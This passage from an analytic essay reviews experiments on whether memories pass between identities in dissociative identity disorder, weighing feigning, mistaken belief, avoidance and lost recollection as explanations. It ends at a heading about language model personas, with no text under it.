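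Bryant's result could mean that each identity had access to a different part of the same life, but it fits equally well with the patient giving answers that suited each identity, since a nine-year-old identity would have no adult past to report. To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed a test that did not depend on what each identity chose to mention.

### Hobbies, favourite foods and sisters' names

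In 2012, Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally used the concealed information test to study whether memories pass between identities. They recruited eleven women with DID in the Netherlands and Belgium, who had been in treatment for the disorder for almost nine years on average and reported between 4 and 39 identities. Each woman chose two identities to take part: a "trauma identity" that reported awareness of a traumatic past, and an "amnesic identity" that reported no memory of it.

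In the first session, the trauma identity answered 20 questions about herself, such as the names of her sisters and best friends, her primary school, her hobby and her favourite food. The patient then switched, and the amnesic identity answered the same questions about herself. Finally, the amnesic identity had to answer them on the trauma identity's behalf, without help from other identities, leaving a blank wherever she didn't know. The researchers excluded one patient because she did not report amnesia for the trauma identity's answers. Another dropped out because she found switching on request too strenuous, which left nine patients.

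The reaction-time test took place two weeks later. The amnesic identity memorised three target words, for example "pancakes" as a food, "painting" as a hobby and "Queen" as music. Words then appeared on a screen one at a time, and she had 800 milliseconds to press "yes" for a target or "no" for anything else. The "no" words included three of her own answers from the questionnaire, three of the trauma identity's answers and twelve irrelevant words. The heading "Do you recognize this word?" stayed on the screen throughout, so pressing "no" should have taken her longer when she recognised a word from either identity's answers.

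The researchers gave the same test to 27 ordinary controls. These women had no second identity, so three more irrelevant words took the place of the trauma identity's answers. The feigning controls were amateur actors with an average of almost 14 years' experience on stage. They had invented two identities and practised switching between them for a week. The researchers explained to them how the test worked and told them to respond no faster or slower to the trauma identity's details than to irrelevant words. The results of 23 actors entered the analysis. These are the average reaction times in milliseconds:

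| Words requiring "no" | Patients | Ordinary controls | Feigning controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant words | 462 | 449 | 471 |
| Trauma identity's details | 487 | 452 | 497 |
| Tested identity's own details | 491 | 480 | 525 |

(For ordinary controls, the middle row shows the extra irrelevant words.)

Patients took about 26 milliseconds longer to reject the trauma identity's details than to reject irrelevant words. The difference was statistically reliable (p = .021) and moderate in size, at just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45). Recognition explains the delay better than word frequency does. Each irrelevant word appeared ten times in a block of trials and each of the trauma identity's details only five times, and people may respond more slowly to rarer words. But ordinary controls saw extra words that were just as rare, and they responded to those only 3 milliseconds more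 slowly than to the other irrelevant words.

Feigning controls showed the same 26-millisecond gap (d = 0.45), although they were trying to hide their recognition. This is good evidence that the test can detect recognition that people try to conceal, but it also means that the test cannot separate patients from people who feign. The feigning controls said afterwards that they had slowed down while working out the "right" answer. Patients may have done the same, or a familiar word may have briefly held their attention without their knowing why, and the reaction times would look alike in both cases.

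### Where the 2012 evidence is weak

The patients' own details were meant to check that the test worked for them. Patients responded 30 milliseconds more slowly to these than to irrelevant words. This gap was slightly larger than the one for the trauma identity's details, but it varied more between patients and was not statistically significant (p = .10). So the test did not reliably detect even the details that the tested identity accepted as hers. Huntjens and colleagues included this benchmark mainly to help interpret a null result, so its failure doesn't cancel the positive finding. But it suggests that nine patients were too few for much confidence, though the researchers describe the statistical power as satisfactory.

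They also report that patients responded equally slowly to both identities' details, as one might expect if both sets were familiar. But finding no difference among nine people is weak evidence that there is none. The printed statistics for this comparison are also inconsistent, since the t value of 0.32 corresponds to a p value of about .76, but the paper gives .11.

The evidence that patients experienced amnesia at all has a similar problem. A week before the reaction-time test, each patient's amnesic identity rated how personally relevant each word was to her, from 1 to 9. Her own details averaged 7.56, the trauma identity's 3.67 and irrelevant words 2.64. The researchers concluded from the p value of .10 for the difference between the last two figures that the trauma identity's details felt no more relevant than irrelevant words. Yet they counted the patients as slower on their own details,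 also with p = .10. Calling both results uncertain would be more consistent. The feigning controls, who knew what amnesia should look like, gave almost identical ratings to the trauma identity's details and to irrelevant words (1.58 and 1.54).

These ratings bear on the objection that the delay reflects only implicit memory, which many accounts of DID say is intact. Huntjens and colleagues answer that implicit memory should have made the trauma identity's details seem somewhat familiar and so raised their relevance ratings. The ratings were a full point higher on average, but the difference was not reliable, so the objection stands.

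Whether a small delay is compatible with amnesia depends on how amnesia is defined. Cardeña, whom the researchers quote, describes dissociative amnesia as a loss of conscious recollection in which the memory may still affect behaviour. A small delay fits this definition. Spiegel, Frischholz and Spira (1993) describe memory stores that function independently of one another, with even procedural memory often separate. A delay is hard to reconcile with this view. Huntjens and colleagues direct their most cautious conclusion at it, saying that their data are inconsistent with separate memory systems and impermeable barriers between them.

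The study is also limited as evidence about old memories. Two weeks before the test, the patient had written down the trauma identity's details on a questionnaire in the laboratory. Remembering the questionnaire could have slowed her responses just as a memory from years ago could. The feigning controls showed the same gap for details they had supplied for an invented identity. Personal details such as a favourite food are also not traumatic memories.

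### Stories and tasks that happened to the patient

In their 2021 paper, Marsh and colleagues instead gave two identities new experiences during the session, so they knew exactly what had happened and which identity had been present. In the first study, identity A listened to a story, the patient switched, and identity B listened to another. One story was about looking at clothes online and telling a friend about the bargains, and the other was about feeding ducks in a park. To make the stories more personal, participants repeated each sentence in the first person ("I am in my house"). The patient then switched back, and the researchers tested identity A on both stories.

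The second study replaced the stories with real activities. In one set, participants put their phone beside a pot plant, found a pamphlet hidden in a book, drew and coloured shapes, and wrote their name and birthday underneath. In the other, they traced a dog, filled cups with water, folded a paper pointer and used it to point at photographs of celebrities, and said which celebrity they most resembled.

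Mostly the same patients, recruited through a hospital programme in Australia, took part in both studies. Nineteen volunteered, but several could not switch or reported interference from a third identity, so the researchers analysed 12 patients in the story study and up to 14 in the activity study. The table gives the share of true sentences that each group recognised:

| Group | First story | Second story | First activities | Second activities |
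|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67% | 35% | 79% | 38% |
| Feigning controls | 83% | 1% | 92% | 3% |
| Never-exposed controls | 86% | 2% | 89% | 10% |
| Fully informed controls | 84% | 88% | 93% | 95% |

(Patients and feigning controls met the second set as identity B and took the test as identity A. Never-exposed controls did not meet the second set at all.)

Patients tested as identity A recognised about a third of the sentences from identity B's story. People who had never heard that story recognised almost none, and patients said "yes" to only 1 to 3% of false sentences, so they were not guessing. Their sensitivity was 1.07 for B's story and 1.06 for B's activities. Identity A evidently had some of B's information, or could at least access it when she saw it in writing.

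This is partial transfer because patients still did much worse on B's material than on A's. Their hit rate fell from 67% for A's story to 35% for B's, and their sensitivity fell from 2.05 to 1.07, so they lost about half. The loss looks more severe against the 88% that fully informed controls recognised, but that comparison is less fair because the patients remembered less in general. They recalled only 20% of the story they had heard as identity A, while the other groups recalled 39 to 53% of theirs, and they also recognised fewer of its sentences. Fully informed controls did not do reliably worse on the second story, and generally poor memory would not explain why patients did. A change of mood after switching could explain some of the drop, as with the context effects that Huntjens describes.

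Patients were also less willing than the other groups to say "yes", even to material they admitted having heard. Their bias score for A's story was 0.51, compared with about 0.20 for the other groups. For B's story, it rose to 1.05. Nearly all of this rise follows from the fall in their sensitivity score, so it isn't separate evidence that patients became more guarded about B's experiences and knew more than they let on, though they may have. The false-alarm rate hardly changed between the stories, and when that rate is fixed, bias rises by half a point for every one-point fall in sensitivity. Patients' sensitivity fell by 0.98, which would raise bias by 0.49, and the actual rise was 0.54.

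Correcting for bias can't rule out denied knowledge either, because it only removes a general reluctance to say "yes". Suppose identity A answers normally about shopping for clothes but rejects any sentence about ducks, because the duck story is B's. Her hit rate for B's story falls while her false-alarm rate stays the same, so she gets a low sensitivity score, like someone who doesn't know the story. The patients' 35% is therefore better read as the minimum share of B's story that they could tell from invented sentences.

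The averages may also hide large differences between patients. In the activity study, the patients' hit rate for B's activities averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some patients must have recognised most of what B had done and others almost nothing. Sensitivity varied as widely in the story study, although this is hard to reconcile with the spread of only 18 points reported there for hit rates. "Partial transfer" could therefore describe a group in which some patients had nearly complete access and others had none that the test could detect.

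The free recall results are less conclusive. Patients recalled 8% of B's story and 13% of B's activities, while the feigning controls recalled nothing from either. The patients' averages were not reliably above those of people who had never encountered the material. Patients also did not recall reliably less of B's material than of A's, although the difference was close to significant in both studies (p = .09 for stories and .057 for activities). Marsh and colleagues call this a trend towards amnesia. Patients recalled so little even of A's story that a difference had little room to appear.

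When participants recognised a sentence, they also said whether they remembered the event or just knew that it had happened. In the story study, patients classed 46% of A's sentences and 17% of B's as remembered. They classed 22% of A's and 27% of B's as known, which did not differ reliably. This suggests that they lost the feeling of having been there more than the knowledge of what happened. But the figures for B's story add up to more than the 35% that patients recognised, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

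### What the actors and the indirect test add

Patients recognised far more of B's material than the feigning controls did, and Marsh and colleagues regard this as inconsistent with feigning. That is reasonable if everyone who feigns behaves like these actors, who answered "no" to practically everything. The actors could win a prize for convincing the researcher, and denying everything was the obvious way to try. Someone with other motives might admit to knowing some things, or lose track of what each identity was supposed to know, as the feigning controls in Huntjens's word-list experiment apparently did. A high recognition score therefore does not rule out feigning in general.

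In a paper from the same larger experiment, Marsh and five colleagues (2018) used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, which is harder to pass by saying "no". Participants use two keys to sort sentences as quickly as they can. Some sentences are plainly true or false, and others describe an event that may or may not have happened to the person. People tend to sort faster when a real event shares a key with the true sentences than when it shares a key with the false ones, so the test gives evidence of a memory without asking whether the person has it. According to the 2021 paper, the results indicated that memories had transferred between identities. This supports reading the 35% as a minimum, but it is not an independent replication because both papers come from one experiment.

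None of this material was traumatic. Patients found the stories more unpleasant than other people did, rating their negative feelings at about 30 and 38 out of 100, compared with about 3 for the fully informed controls. But feeding ducks is not the kind of event that amnesia is supposed to protect a person from, and the memory was at most about an hour old. Researchers can hardly create trauma in the laboratory, so they have instead looked at how patients respond to words connected with traumas they report.

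### Trauma words chosen for each patient

Trauma words do not mean the same to every patient, so Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*, describe a way to choose them individually. Participants rated 278 Dutch words for how relevant they were to themselves and how negative they were. For each person, the researchers selected the words that scored highest on both scales as relevant trauma words, and trauma words with a relevance of zero as a comparison. Participants rated their selected words again about six weeks later.

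Thirteen patients did this in two identities, a neutral one that avoids thinking about trauma and a trauma-related one. Eleven actors played the same two roles. In a comparison group, healthy people stood in for the neutral identity and people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) for the trauma-related one. Patients rated relevant trauma words as highly negative even in their neutral identity. The healthy people rated theirs as less negative, and the actors' ratings were in between.

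Strouza and colleagues conclude that the actors could not perfectly imitate DID. A simpler reading is that people with a history of trauma dislike trauma words more than actors do, whichever identity they are in. Self-relevance ratings differed between the two identities, but the size of that difference was not reliably different in patients than in the other groups (p = .145). The ratings are also self-reports, so a patient who denies a memory can rate its words as irrelevant too.

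Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved*, tested transfer more directly with individual words. They studied 14 patients in a trauma-avoidant identity, 16 actors playing such an identity and 16 healthy controls. Participants saw words and decided whether each was relevant to them, while the researchers recorded their reaction times and brain activity. The words included trauma words relevant to the trauma-avoidant identity, trauma words from the trauma-related identity and trauma words relevant to neither identity.

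The trauma-avoidant identity responded faster to the trauma-related identity's words than to irrelevant words, and its reaction times to them did not differ from those to its own words. If the trauma-related identity's words had meant nothing to it, it should have responded to them as it did to the irrelevant ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the information was available to both identities. This is the closest these experiments come to testing memory of trauma, though, as usual, groups of 14 to 16 people may be too small to reveal a real difference between the two identities' words.

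In patients, the other identity's trauma words also produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas of the brain and less in the anterior cingulate cortex. Dimitrova and colleagues interpret this pattern as increased control over personal knowledge of trauma, and propose the term "inter-identity avoidance" instead of amnesia. Activity in these areas is not specific enough to establish that interpretation, because researchers also link frontal and parietal areas to working memory and attention, which a difficult decision about oneself would require with or without avoidance.

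### Judging a word and looking for a capital letter

Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*, compared two tasks in the same Dutch research project. In the "overt" task, participants again decided whether each word was relevant to them. In the "covert" task, they saw the same words with or without a capital letter in an odd place, as in "asSault", and only had to say whether there was a capital. The word's meaning didn't matter for that decision, so if a trauma word slowed a participant down, its meaning had presumably distracted her.

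The study compared 14 patients and 14 feigning actors, each in two identities, with a paired group of 14 healthy people and 14 people with PTSD. Participants took longer to judge whether a word was relevant to their lives than to look for a capital letter. The researchers describe this as an effect of consciousness. But the words were fully visible in both tasks and only the question changed, so the relevance question may simply take longer to answer.

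More importantly, this analysis did not include a set of words from the identity who was not being tested. It compared relevant trauma words with irrelevant trauma words and neutral ones, so it can show whether patients respond differently to personal words, but not whether one identity has access to another's memories.

Patients' reaction times did not differ reliably between relevant and irrelevant trauma words either. Only the paired comparison group was reliably slower for the relevant ones. Patients were slower overall than both other groups, which the researchers see as support for avoidance of trauma-related information. But patients were also slower in an analysis that included only irrelevant trauma words and neutral words. Avoiding traumatic memories would not obviously slow someone's response to a neutral word, whereas tiredness, medication or depression might.

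The brain results are similarly ambiguous. Patients showed more activity in frontal and parietal areas when they judged relevance than when they looked for capitals, which the researchers attribute to cognitive control. However, they had predicted more frontal activity during the capital-letter task. Some of the reported differences also passed only a lenient statistical threshold, without correction for the many places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. The finding may be real, but it is not strong evidence for the theory, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and interpreted the result as support afterward.

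### When faster and slower responses both count as recognition

In the 2012 study, slower responses to another identity's details indicated recognition, while in the 2024 study, the researchers took faster responses as a sign of it. Both interpretations can be reasonable because the tasks differed. In the 2012 concealed information test, a patient had to say "no" to a word that she may have recognised, and the conflict slowed her down. In the 2024 study, a patient had to decide whether a trauma word was relevant to her, and a familiar word may have been easier to place than an unfamiliar one. If she had already decided that the word concerned another identity, she could also reject it quickly.

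That explanation makes sense, but it isn't certain enough to predict whether people will respond faster or more slowly. In the 2025 study, people in the paired comparison group, who had no amnesia between identities, responded more slowly to relevant trauma words than to irrelevant ones. Strouza and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hermans and colleagues in which patients responded faster to covertly presented emotional material in a trauma-avoidant identity and more slowly in a trauma-related one, the opposite of what control groups did. They suggest that differences between methods explain the conflicting results. If so, interpreting a fast or slow response requires knowing how the same person responds to comparable material that she admits to knowing.

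The tested identity's own words provide that comparison. If she recognises another identity's words, they should slow her down or speed her up, relative to irrelevant words, just as her own words do. If they mean nothing to her, they should have the same effect as irrelevant words. The prediction for recognised words can therefore fail whether her own words slow her down or speed her up. It failed for ordinary controls in the 2012 study, who slowed down for their own details but hardly at all for the extra words that had no connection with them. Had patients produced the same pattern, it would have been good evidence for amnesia.

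So an experiment could refute the claim that patients recognise another identity's information, provided that it includes both kinds of comparison words and the patients' own words have a clear effect. In the 2012 study, it was uncertain whether patients showed that effect, but a larger sample could settle this.

The claim that patients avoid the information is harder to test. Strouza and colleagues say when describing their method that slower responses indicate more mental processing and faster ones suggest avoidance, but they conclude that the patients' slower responses support avoidance. If both faster and slower responses count as evidence of avoidance, no reaction time can count against it. It would be fairer to predict beforehand that trauma words, relative to neutral words, will slow patients more than they slow people who are equally slow in general. The patients in this study showed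 no reliable difference between neutral words and irrelevant trauma words, or between relevant and irrelevant trauma words.

Even a clear result with trauma words would not show how much a patient can remember. An identity may find "assault" familiar because she knows that an assault happened, because it came up in therapy, or because she can recall the event itself. Researchers could distinguish these only by asking about details of the event, and they would need an independent record of it to check her answers.

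## Why do patients report amnesia for material they can be shown to hold?

Huntjens's thesis reprints the case of a patient, Rebecca, who curled up in her chair during a psychotherapy session, whispered "hide", and hid on the floor until the session ended. Later that day, she telephoned to apologise for not coming. When the therapist told her she had come, she seemed confused and said he must be lying. In surveys the thesis cites, 95 to 100% of patients with DID reported blank spells for times when another identity was in control.

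Nobody tested what Rebecca remembered. The experiments suggest she might well have been able to tell true descriptions of the session from invented ones, but that would not explain why she made the telephone call.

### Four explanations

Rebecca may have been feigning. In that case, she remembered the session, knew that she remembered it, and said otherwise.

She may also have been sincerely mistaken about her own memory, which is the explanation Huntjens favours. On this account, patients retrieve memories normally, but someone who is convinced that she consists of several people with separate memories may treat a retrieved memory as another person's and not use it. Psychologists call such beliefs about one's own memory meta-memory. Huntjens describes the patient as deciding not to use what she has retrieved, which comes close to feigning, except that she believes her own denial.

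Avoidance would happen earlier. Rebecca might turn away from the memory before it fully came to mind, on purpose or out of habit. Elzinga and colleagues similarly proposed that patients inhibit some memories during retrieval.

Finally, Rebecca may have lost conscious recollection of the session while the memory still affects her in other ways. The following week, the room might make her uneasy and she might read the word "hide" slightly faster, even though she can't recall the session however hard she tries.

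These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Which memories should seem to be missing | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|
| Feigning | Whichever ones the role requires | A good enough reason to stop pretending |
| Mistaken belief | Any that she assigns to another identity, pleasant or not | Questions she can answer without claiming the memory as hers |
| Avoidance | Mainly threatening ones | Cues that leave her no chance to turn away |
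| Lost recollection | The experience of having been there, but not priming or familiarity | Neither a reward nor a change in the question |

More than one of them could be true of the same patient, and different patients may need different explanations.

### A test designed to catch feigning

Interviews are a poor way to detect feigning. Schacter (1986), writing about claims of amnesia in court cases, found no evidence that experts could accurately tell genuine from simulated amnesia. The researcher in Marsh's experiments also could not reliably distinguish patients from actors by how amnesic they seemed.

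Huntjens, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder*, used a multiple-choice recognition test instead. They gave it to 22 patients, matched feigning controls, ordinary controls and guessers who knew nothing about the material. The guessers were needed because wrong answers are rarely all equally plausible, so people who don't know the answer to a four-option question may not have the 75% error rate expected from blind choice.

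Patients and feigning controls both chose wrong answers more often than chance would produce, which suggests that they had some way of telling which answers were right.

The researchers also looked at which wrong answers people chose, as some were closer to the truth than others. In an invented example, if a woman in a story wore a red coat, "an orange coat" would be a near miss and "a swimsuit" would be implausible. Someone who feigns carefully has to consider which errors look natural. Patients and feigning controls preferred different kinds of wrong answers, and the researchers concluded that patients were not following a well-thought-out strategy of simulation. They did not conclude that the patients were lying, but suggested that DID involves incorrect beliefs about one's own memory rather than an inability to retrieve memories.

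That last step, which infers a sincere belief from the pattern of errors, is the weakest part of the argument. The feigning controls had instructions to simulate amnesia, and a patient who feigned it without instructions might choose her wrong answers less carefully. The difference between patients and controls is therefore evidence against only one kind of feigning.

A mistaken belief that she has amnesia also doesn't obviously predict that a patient will make more errors than someone who is guessing. If she sincerely thinks she is guessing, she will probably pick the answer that comes to mind, which will often be right. To do worse than chance, she has to avoid that answer. She might do so without lying if the answer feels as though it belongs to somebody else, but the belief would then have to affect which answers she picks, as well as make her say "I don't remember".

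The result does not rule out lost recollection either. A patient could avoid an option because it felt vaguely familiar, even if she could not recall where she had come across it. The researchers' statement that patients have no actual inability to retrieve is therefore too strong. They showed that information about the right answers influenced patients as a group, but a group average does not show how many of the 22 patients were avoiding those answers.

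Other comparisons with feigning controls had mixed results. Marsh and colleagues' patients recognised far more of the other identity's story than the actors did, but patients in the Dutch word-list study accepted fewer of the other identity's words than feigning controls did. If patients were generally feigning, their results did not consistently match those of either control group.

In *Trauma-related self-defining memories and future goals in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Huntjens, Wessel and colleagues (2016) asked participants for their goals for the future and their self-defining memories, the ones a person regards as central to who she is. Feigning controls gave memories and goals that suited whichever identity they were playing. In patients, trauma played a central part in both identities. Huntjens and colleagues took this as a sign that patients were not intentionally producing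 differences between their identities. It is good evidence that patients weren't acting out the obvious differences, since a deliberate performer could easily have given the trauma-avoiding identity a happier life.

Still, these are group results, and none of them can clear or convict an individual.

### Remembering, knowing and owning a memory

If the amnesia is a loss of conscious recollection, patients should give fewer "remember" judgements after a switch but no fewer "know" judgements.

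The story experiment roughly fits this. Patients classed far fewer sentences from the other identity's story as remembered, while the share they classed as known hardly changed. But in the word-list experiment, the drop in "remember" answers for the first list did not differ reliably between patients and ordinary controls, who had not switched identities. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because stories told in the first person may give people more to recollect than a list of vegetables does.

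But a patient who answers "remember" is also making a statement about herself. If she can picture the ducks but thinks the memory belongs to another identity, she may well answer "know", just like a patient who can't picture them. The story result therefore supports mistaken belief as an explanation about as well as it supports lost recollection.

Questions about detail could help distinguish a patient who recollects a story but disowns the memory from one who only finds the story familiar. Researchers could ask whether a man or a woman read the story, or which of two true sentences came first, and tell the patient that she need not say whose memory it is. She should do well if she recollects the story but badly if it only feels familiar.

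The word-list study tested this roughly by asking which list each word came from, but even ordinary controls did little better than chance, so the test could show little loss of recollection in patients. Patients tended to assign the other identity's words to their own list, which fits the mistaken belief. Someone who believes she can remember only her own experiences would conclude that any word she recognises came from her own list. But the feigning controls made the same mistake, so it doesn't distinguish the mistaken belief from feigning.

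Patients' relevance ratings don't separate the explanations either. In the 2012 study, amnesic identities rated the trauma identity's details low for personal relevance. A patient would do this if she had forgotten the details or was pretending to have forgotten them. But a patient who knew that another identity likes pancakes would also rate that detail low, because the question was how much pancakes matter to her.

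An earlier step in that study is harder for the mistaken-belief account to explain. The amnesic identity had to fill in the questionnaire on the trauma identity's behalf, and she left blanks. Writing down another identity's favourite food didn't require her to claim any memory as her own. If patients retrieve such facts normally and only disown them, it is odd that they could not supply them here. Perhaps a patient who is sure she can't access a memory doesn't search for it. This is a sensible extension of the account, but it makes the belief a cause of failed retrieval, whereas in Huntjens's original version retrieval succeeds.

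Indirect tests do little to distinguish the four explanations because all four allow for priming. A person who feigns amnesia, avoids a memory or disowns it may have no more control over priming than someone who has lost conscious recollection. Lost recollection differs from the other three in that no change of motive or wording should restore the memory, but none of these experiments tried to restore it.

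Some of the missing memory may simply come from poor concentration during learning. Vissia, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociative identity state-dependent working memory in dissociative identity disorder*, gave 14 patients a task in which they had to respond whenever an item matched the one a set number of items earlier. Patients missed more matches in a trauma-related identity than in a neutral one, while people feigning DID showed no reliable difference. If patients concentrate less well in some identities, they will also learn less in them, and any identity tested later will remember less.

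This possibility matters for the story experiment, in which identity B heard the second story but only identity A took the test. Without B's score, it isn't clear how much of the loss occurred between the identities and how much was because B hadn't taken in the story well.

### Avoidance instead of amnesia

A research group that regards DID as a trauma disorder, and has mostly studied it with brain scans, makes the case for avoidance. In *Behavioural and Neurocorrelates of Self-relevance Processing in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, a conference presentation, Reinders, Strouza and Dimitrova (2023) said that "inter-identity avoidance" is probably a better term than "inter-identity amnesia". They acknowledged that their behavioural measures did not support amnesia, and said that this agreed with earlier reports.

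*Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* argues that patients have the knowledge but avoid it. Reaction times suggested that the trauma-avoidant identity had access to the other identity's information. Brain activity in that identity resembled patterns that the researchers had previously linked to avoiding trauma-related information.

Huntjens's group and Reinders's group both think information passes between identities, but they disagree about why patients say it doesn't.

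Patients may avoid trauma, but avoidance alone probably doesn't explain why only one identity reports amnesia. In the 2016 study, Huntjens and colleagues found that a higher proportion of goals involved avoiding something in patients than in people with PTSD, who scored about the same as healthy controls. This was true of patients both in the identity that reports the trauma and in the one that denies it. Trauma was also central to the memories that patients retrieved in both identities, which is hard to reconcile with one of them successfully keeping it out of mind.

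Another difficulty is how researchers choose the identities. Vissia and colleagues, whose study belonged to the same long-running project, required the neutral identity to be one that tried to mentally avoid traumatic memories, and the trauma-related identity to be one that could recollect them. Patients and their therapists proposed the identities, and two researchers confirmed that they were suitable. Because the identities were selected partly for avoidance, finding it in such a sample is weak evidence that it is the usual reason for inter-identity amnesia.

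The results with neutral material also fit poorly with avoidance. Patients lost about half of what another identity had learned about feeding ducks, and it is not clear why anyone would avoid that. Elzinga and colleagues found no sign that switching shut out threatening words more than neutral ones. Patients may avoid everything that belongs to the other identity because it reminds them of her, but then avoidance predicts almost the same results as the mistaken belief, which also depends on whose memory it is.

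To separate these two explanations, an experiment would have to vary how threatening the material is and which identity learned it. Two identities could each learn both threatening and neutral material, then each be tested on all of it. If patients avoid threatening memories, they should have trouble with threatening material even when the identity being tested learned it herself. If they disown other identities' memories, they should have trouble with the other identity's material even when it is harmless. A loss confined to the other identity's threatening material would suggest that both avoidance and disowning are involved.

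As a second check, researchers could ask a patient to say whatever comes to mind, or what the other identity would answer, and require an answer every time. A patient who disowns memories should then give more correct answers, because she no longer has to claim the memories as her own. A patient who avoids them should improve much less, because she would still have to bring the unpleasant material to mind. Someone who is feigning might also improve, so the experiment would still need feigning controls.

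### Objections to the experiments

Some specialists think the experiments missed the amnesia because they tested the wrong patients. Nijenhuis and colleagues, who regard DID as a structural division of the personality, object that patients in treatment who can switch in a controlled way may not represent naturally occurring amnesia. Huntjens, Rijkeboer and Arntz (2020), in *Schematherapy in DID*, reply that patients had to report complete amnesia between the two identities, and that the final analyses excluded anyone who did not. They also point out that Reinders's studies, which Nijenhuis co-authored and cites in support of his view, used comparable patients.

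This is a good answer to the suggestion that the patients no longer had amnesia to report. The exclusions should even have made amnesia easier to find, since they removed the people who admitted to remembering something. The answer is weaker for the worry about switching, because Rebecca was frightened when she changed identity and did not do it at a researcher's request. A switch under stress could affect memory differently from one a patient makes calmly in a laboratory, and none of the experiments can rule this out.

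The objection that the tests used neutral material has also been only partly answered. Huntjens and colleagues note that the DSM-5 criterion covers everyday events as well as traumatic ones, so ordinary material is a fair test of what the manual describes. They add that therapists selected the trauma-related words for the 2007 experiment, and that patients supplied personal material themselves in later studies. This answers the charge that researchers used only neutral words, such as the names of vegetables and furniture, but recognising a trauma-related word is still very different from recalling a trauma.

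Delays were also short, from about an hour to two weeks, compared with the years over which patients report amnesia.

Other studies followed people whose trauma was documented at the time, so they have the independent record that the DID experiments lack. *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026), a review in the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, reports that 14 to 38% of the people in such studies did not mention the event later, particularly when nobody asked about it directly. Some may have forgotten it in the ordinary way, been too young to remember it or chosen not to talk about it. These studies did not compare identities, so they don't show whether one identity could have remembered what another did not mention.

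Small samples are a problem for both sides. Nine or 14 patients can be enough to show that some memory transfers between identities, if the effect is large, but they are rarely enough to show that nothing is lost. We therefore have much better evidence that the amnesia is incomplete than that each identity can access everything.

The number of papers also overstates the number of patients studied. Roepke and colleagues found 272 studies of DID and related diagnoses published between 1980 and 2025, and noted that many reuse the same samples of 11 or 32 patients. Memory studies reuse samples too. The two papers by Marsh and colleagues came from one experiment with 19 patients, and Huntjens's early word-list, priming and skill studies all drew on one group of 31. If those patients were unusual in some way, every paper about them would reflect it.

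Huntjens and colleagues answer that at least six independent laboratories have replicated transfer, and call the evidence robust and consistent. Their count is slightly too high, because John Allen co-wrote two of the studies, from 2000 and 2008, that they list as coming from separate laboratories. They also include Eich's group, which found transfer on one task but not on another, and Elzinga's, which found that deliberate remembering fell by half. All of these studies found some transfer between identities, but not all found that everything transferred.

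The 2026 review concludes that most experiments have not objectively confirmed the amnesia that patients describe, and it cites Elzinga's study as one of these. That is a fair reading if "amnesia" means a complete barrier. But a narrative review summarises studies without pooling their results, so this one does not estimate how much memory patients lose.

### The dispute over brain evidence

Some researchers hope to find a biological sign of amnesia that does not rely on patients' reports. In a 2012 study by Reinders and colleagues, patients listened to recordings about their own reported traumas, and their heart rates, brain activity and feelings differed according to which identity was present. Controls who feigned different identities heard about milder unpleasant experiences of their own and showed smaller differences.

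Huntjens and colleagues accept that these reactions were real but deny that they measure memory, because the patients only listened and nobody tested their recall. People can also react strongly to something that never happened. In an experiment by McNally and colleagues, people who believed that aliens had abducted them listened to accounts of their abductions, and their bodies responded about as strongly as those of PTSD patients who heard about real traumas. By the same reasoning, a patient who believes that a trauma happened to somebody else might react less strongly to it, even if she remembers it.

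The wider search for a brain marker has produced inconsistent results. *The neuroscience of dissociative amnesia and repressed memory* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 papers, most of them about people who had lost memories but did not have DID. Nineteen papers implicated the prefrontal cortex, though not the same part of it, 14 implicated the temporal cortex, and only six implicated the hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories. Differences in scanning methods and tasks could explain some of this variation. But in many studies the task had nothing to do with the missing memories. In one, participants relaxed, and in another they sorted real words from invented ones. Several papers did not explain how the amnesia was diagnosed, and many did not rule out feigning or brain damage.

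Huntjens co-wrote this review, so it is not a neutral verdict on the dispute. But its criticisms of the tasks are easy to check, and they hold whichever theory of DID is right.

One of the 33 papers did study DID. Dimitrova and colleagues compared 32 patients with 43 other people and found that part of the hippocampus was smaller in the patients. They described this as a biomarker of dissociative amnesia. The difference might help explain why patients have poorer memories in general. But all of a patient's identities share one hippocampus, and its size doesn't change when she switches, so it cannot explain why one identity reports a memory that another denies a few minutes later.

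### Should the criterion say that the amnesia is subjective?

In 2012, Huntjens and colleagues proposed changing the diagnostic criterion to emphasise that the amnesia is subjective. DSM-IV, the manual then in force, required an "inability to recall important personal information". If one identity can be shown to recognise what another knows, patients may not have the inability this wording describes.

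The next edition replaced "inability" with recurrent gaps in recall, which is an improvement, but the criterion still does not specify that the patient's own report of a gap is enough. According to Roepke and colleagues, the current international classification, ICD-11, treats amnesia as typical of DID but not essential, and nobody has published a detailed discussion of why it changed. Someone who reports no amnesia can therefore qualify for the diagnosis under ICD-11 but not under the DSM. Neither manual has adopted the 2012 proposal.

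In practice, clinicians already diagnose subjective amnesia. The standard interview for dissociative disorders includes the question "Have you ever felt as if there were large gaps in your memory?" The interviewer also notes any amnesia that appears during the conversation, but this too depends on what the patient says she has forgotten. Roepke and colleagues point out that the patient's own perception is sufficient for a diagnosis with all current instruments. A criterion worded as "reports recurrent gaps" would describe what clinicians actually establish.

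It would be a mistake to rewrite the DSM's amnesia criterion to describe a false belief in amnesia, because the experiments don't rule out partial memory loss. They have tested only whether material passes between identities who switch on request. They have not examined blank spells like Rebecca's, or gaps in childhood memory, which the criterion also covers.

The choice of explanation also affects treatment. Roepke and colleagues advise therapists to acknowledge what patients experience but correct the assumption that no memories pass between identities. That makes sense if the assumption keeps a patient from using her memories. If she is avoiding them because they frighten her, she could accept the correction and still be unable to say what happened in the session.

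## Do language model personas use facts they say they do not know?

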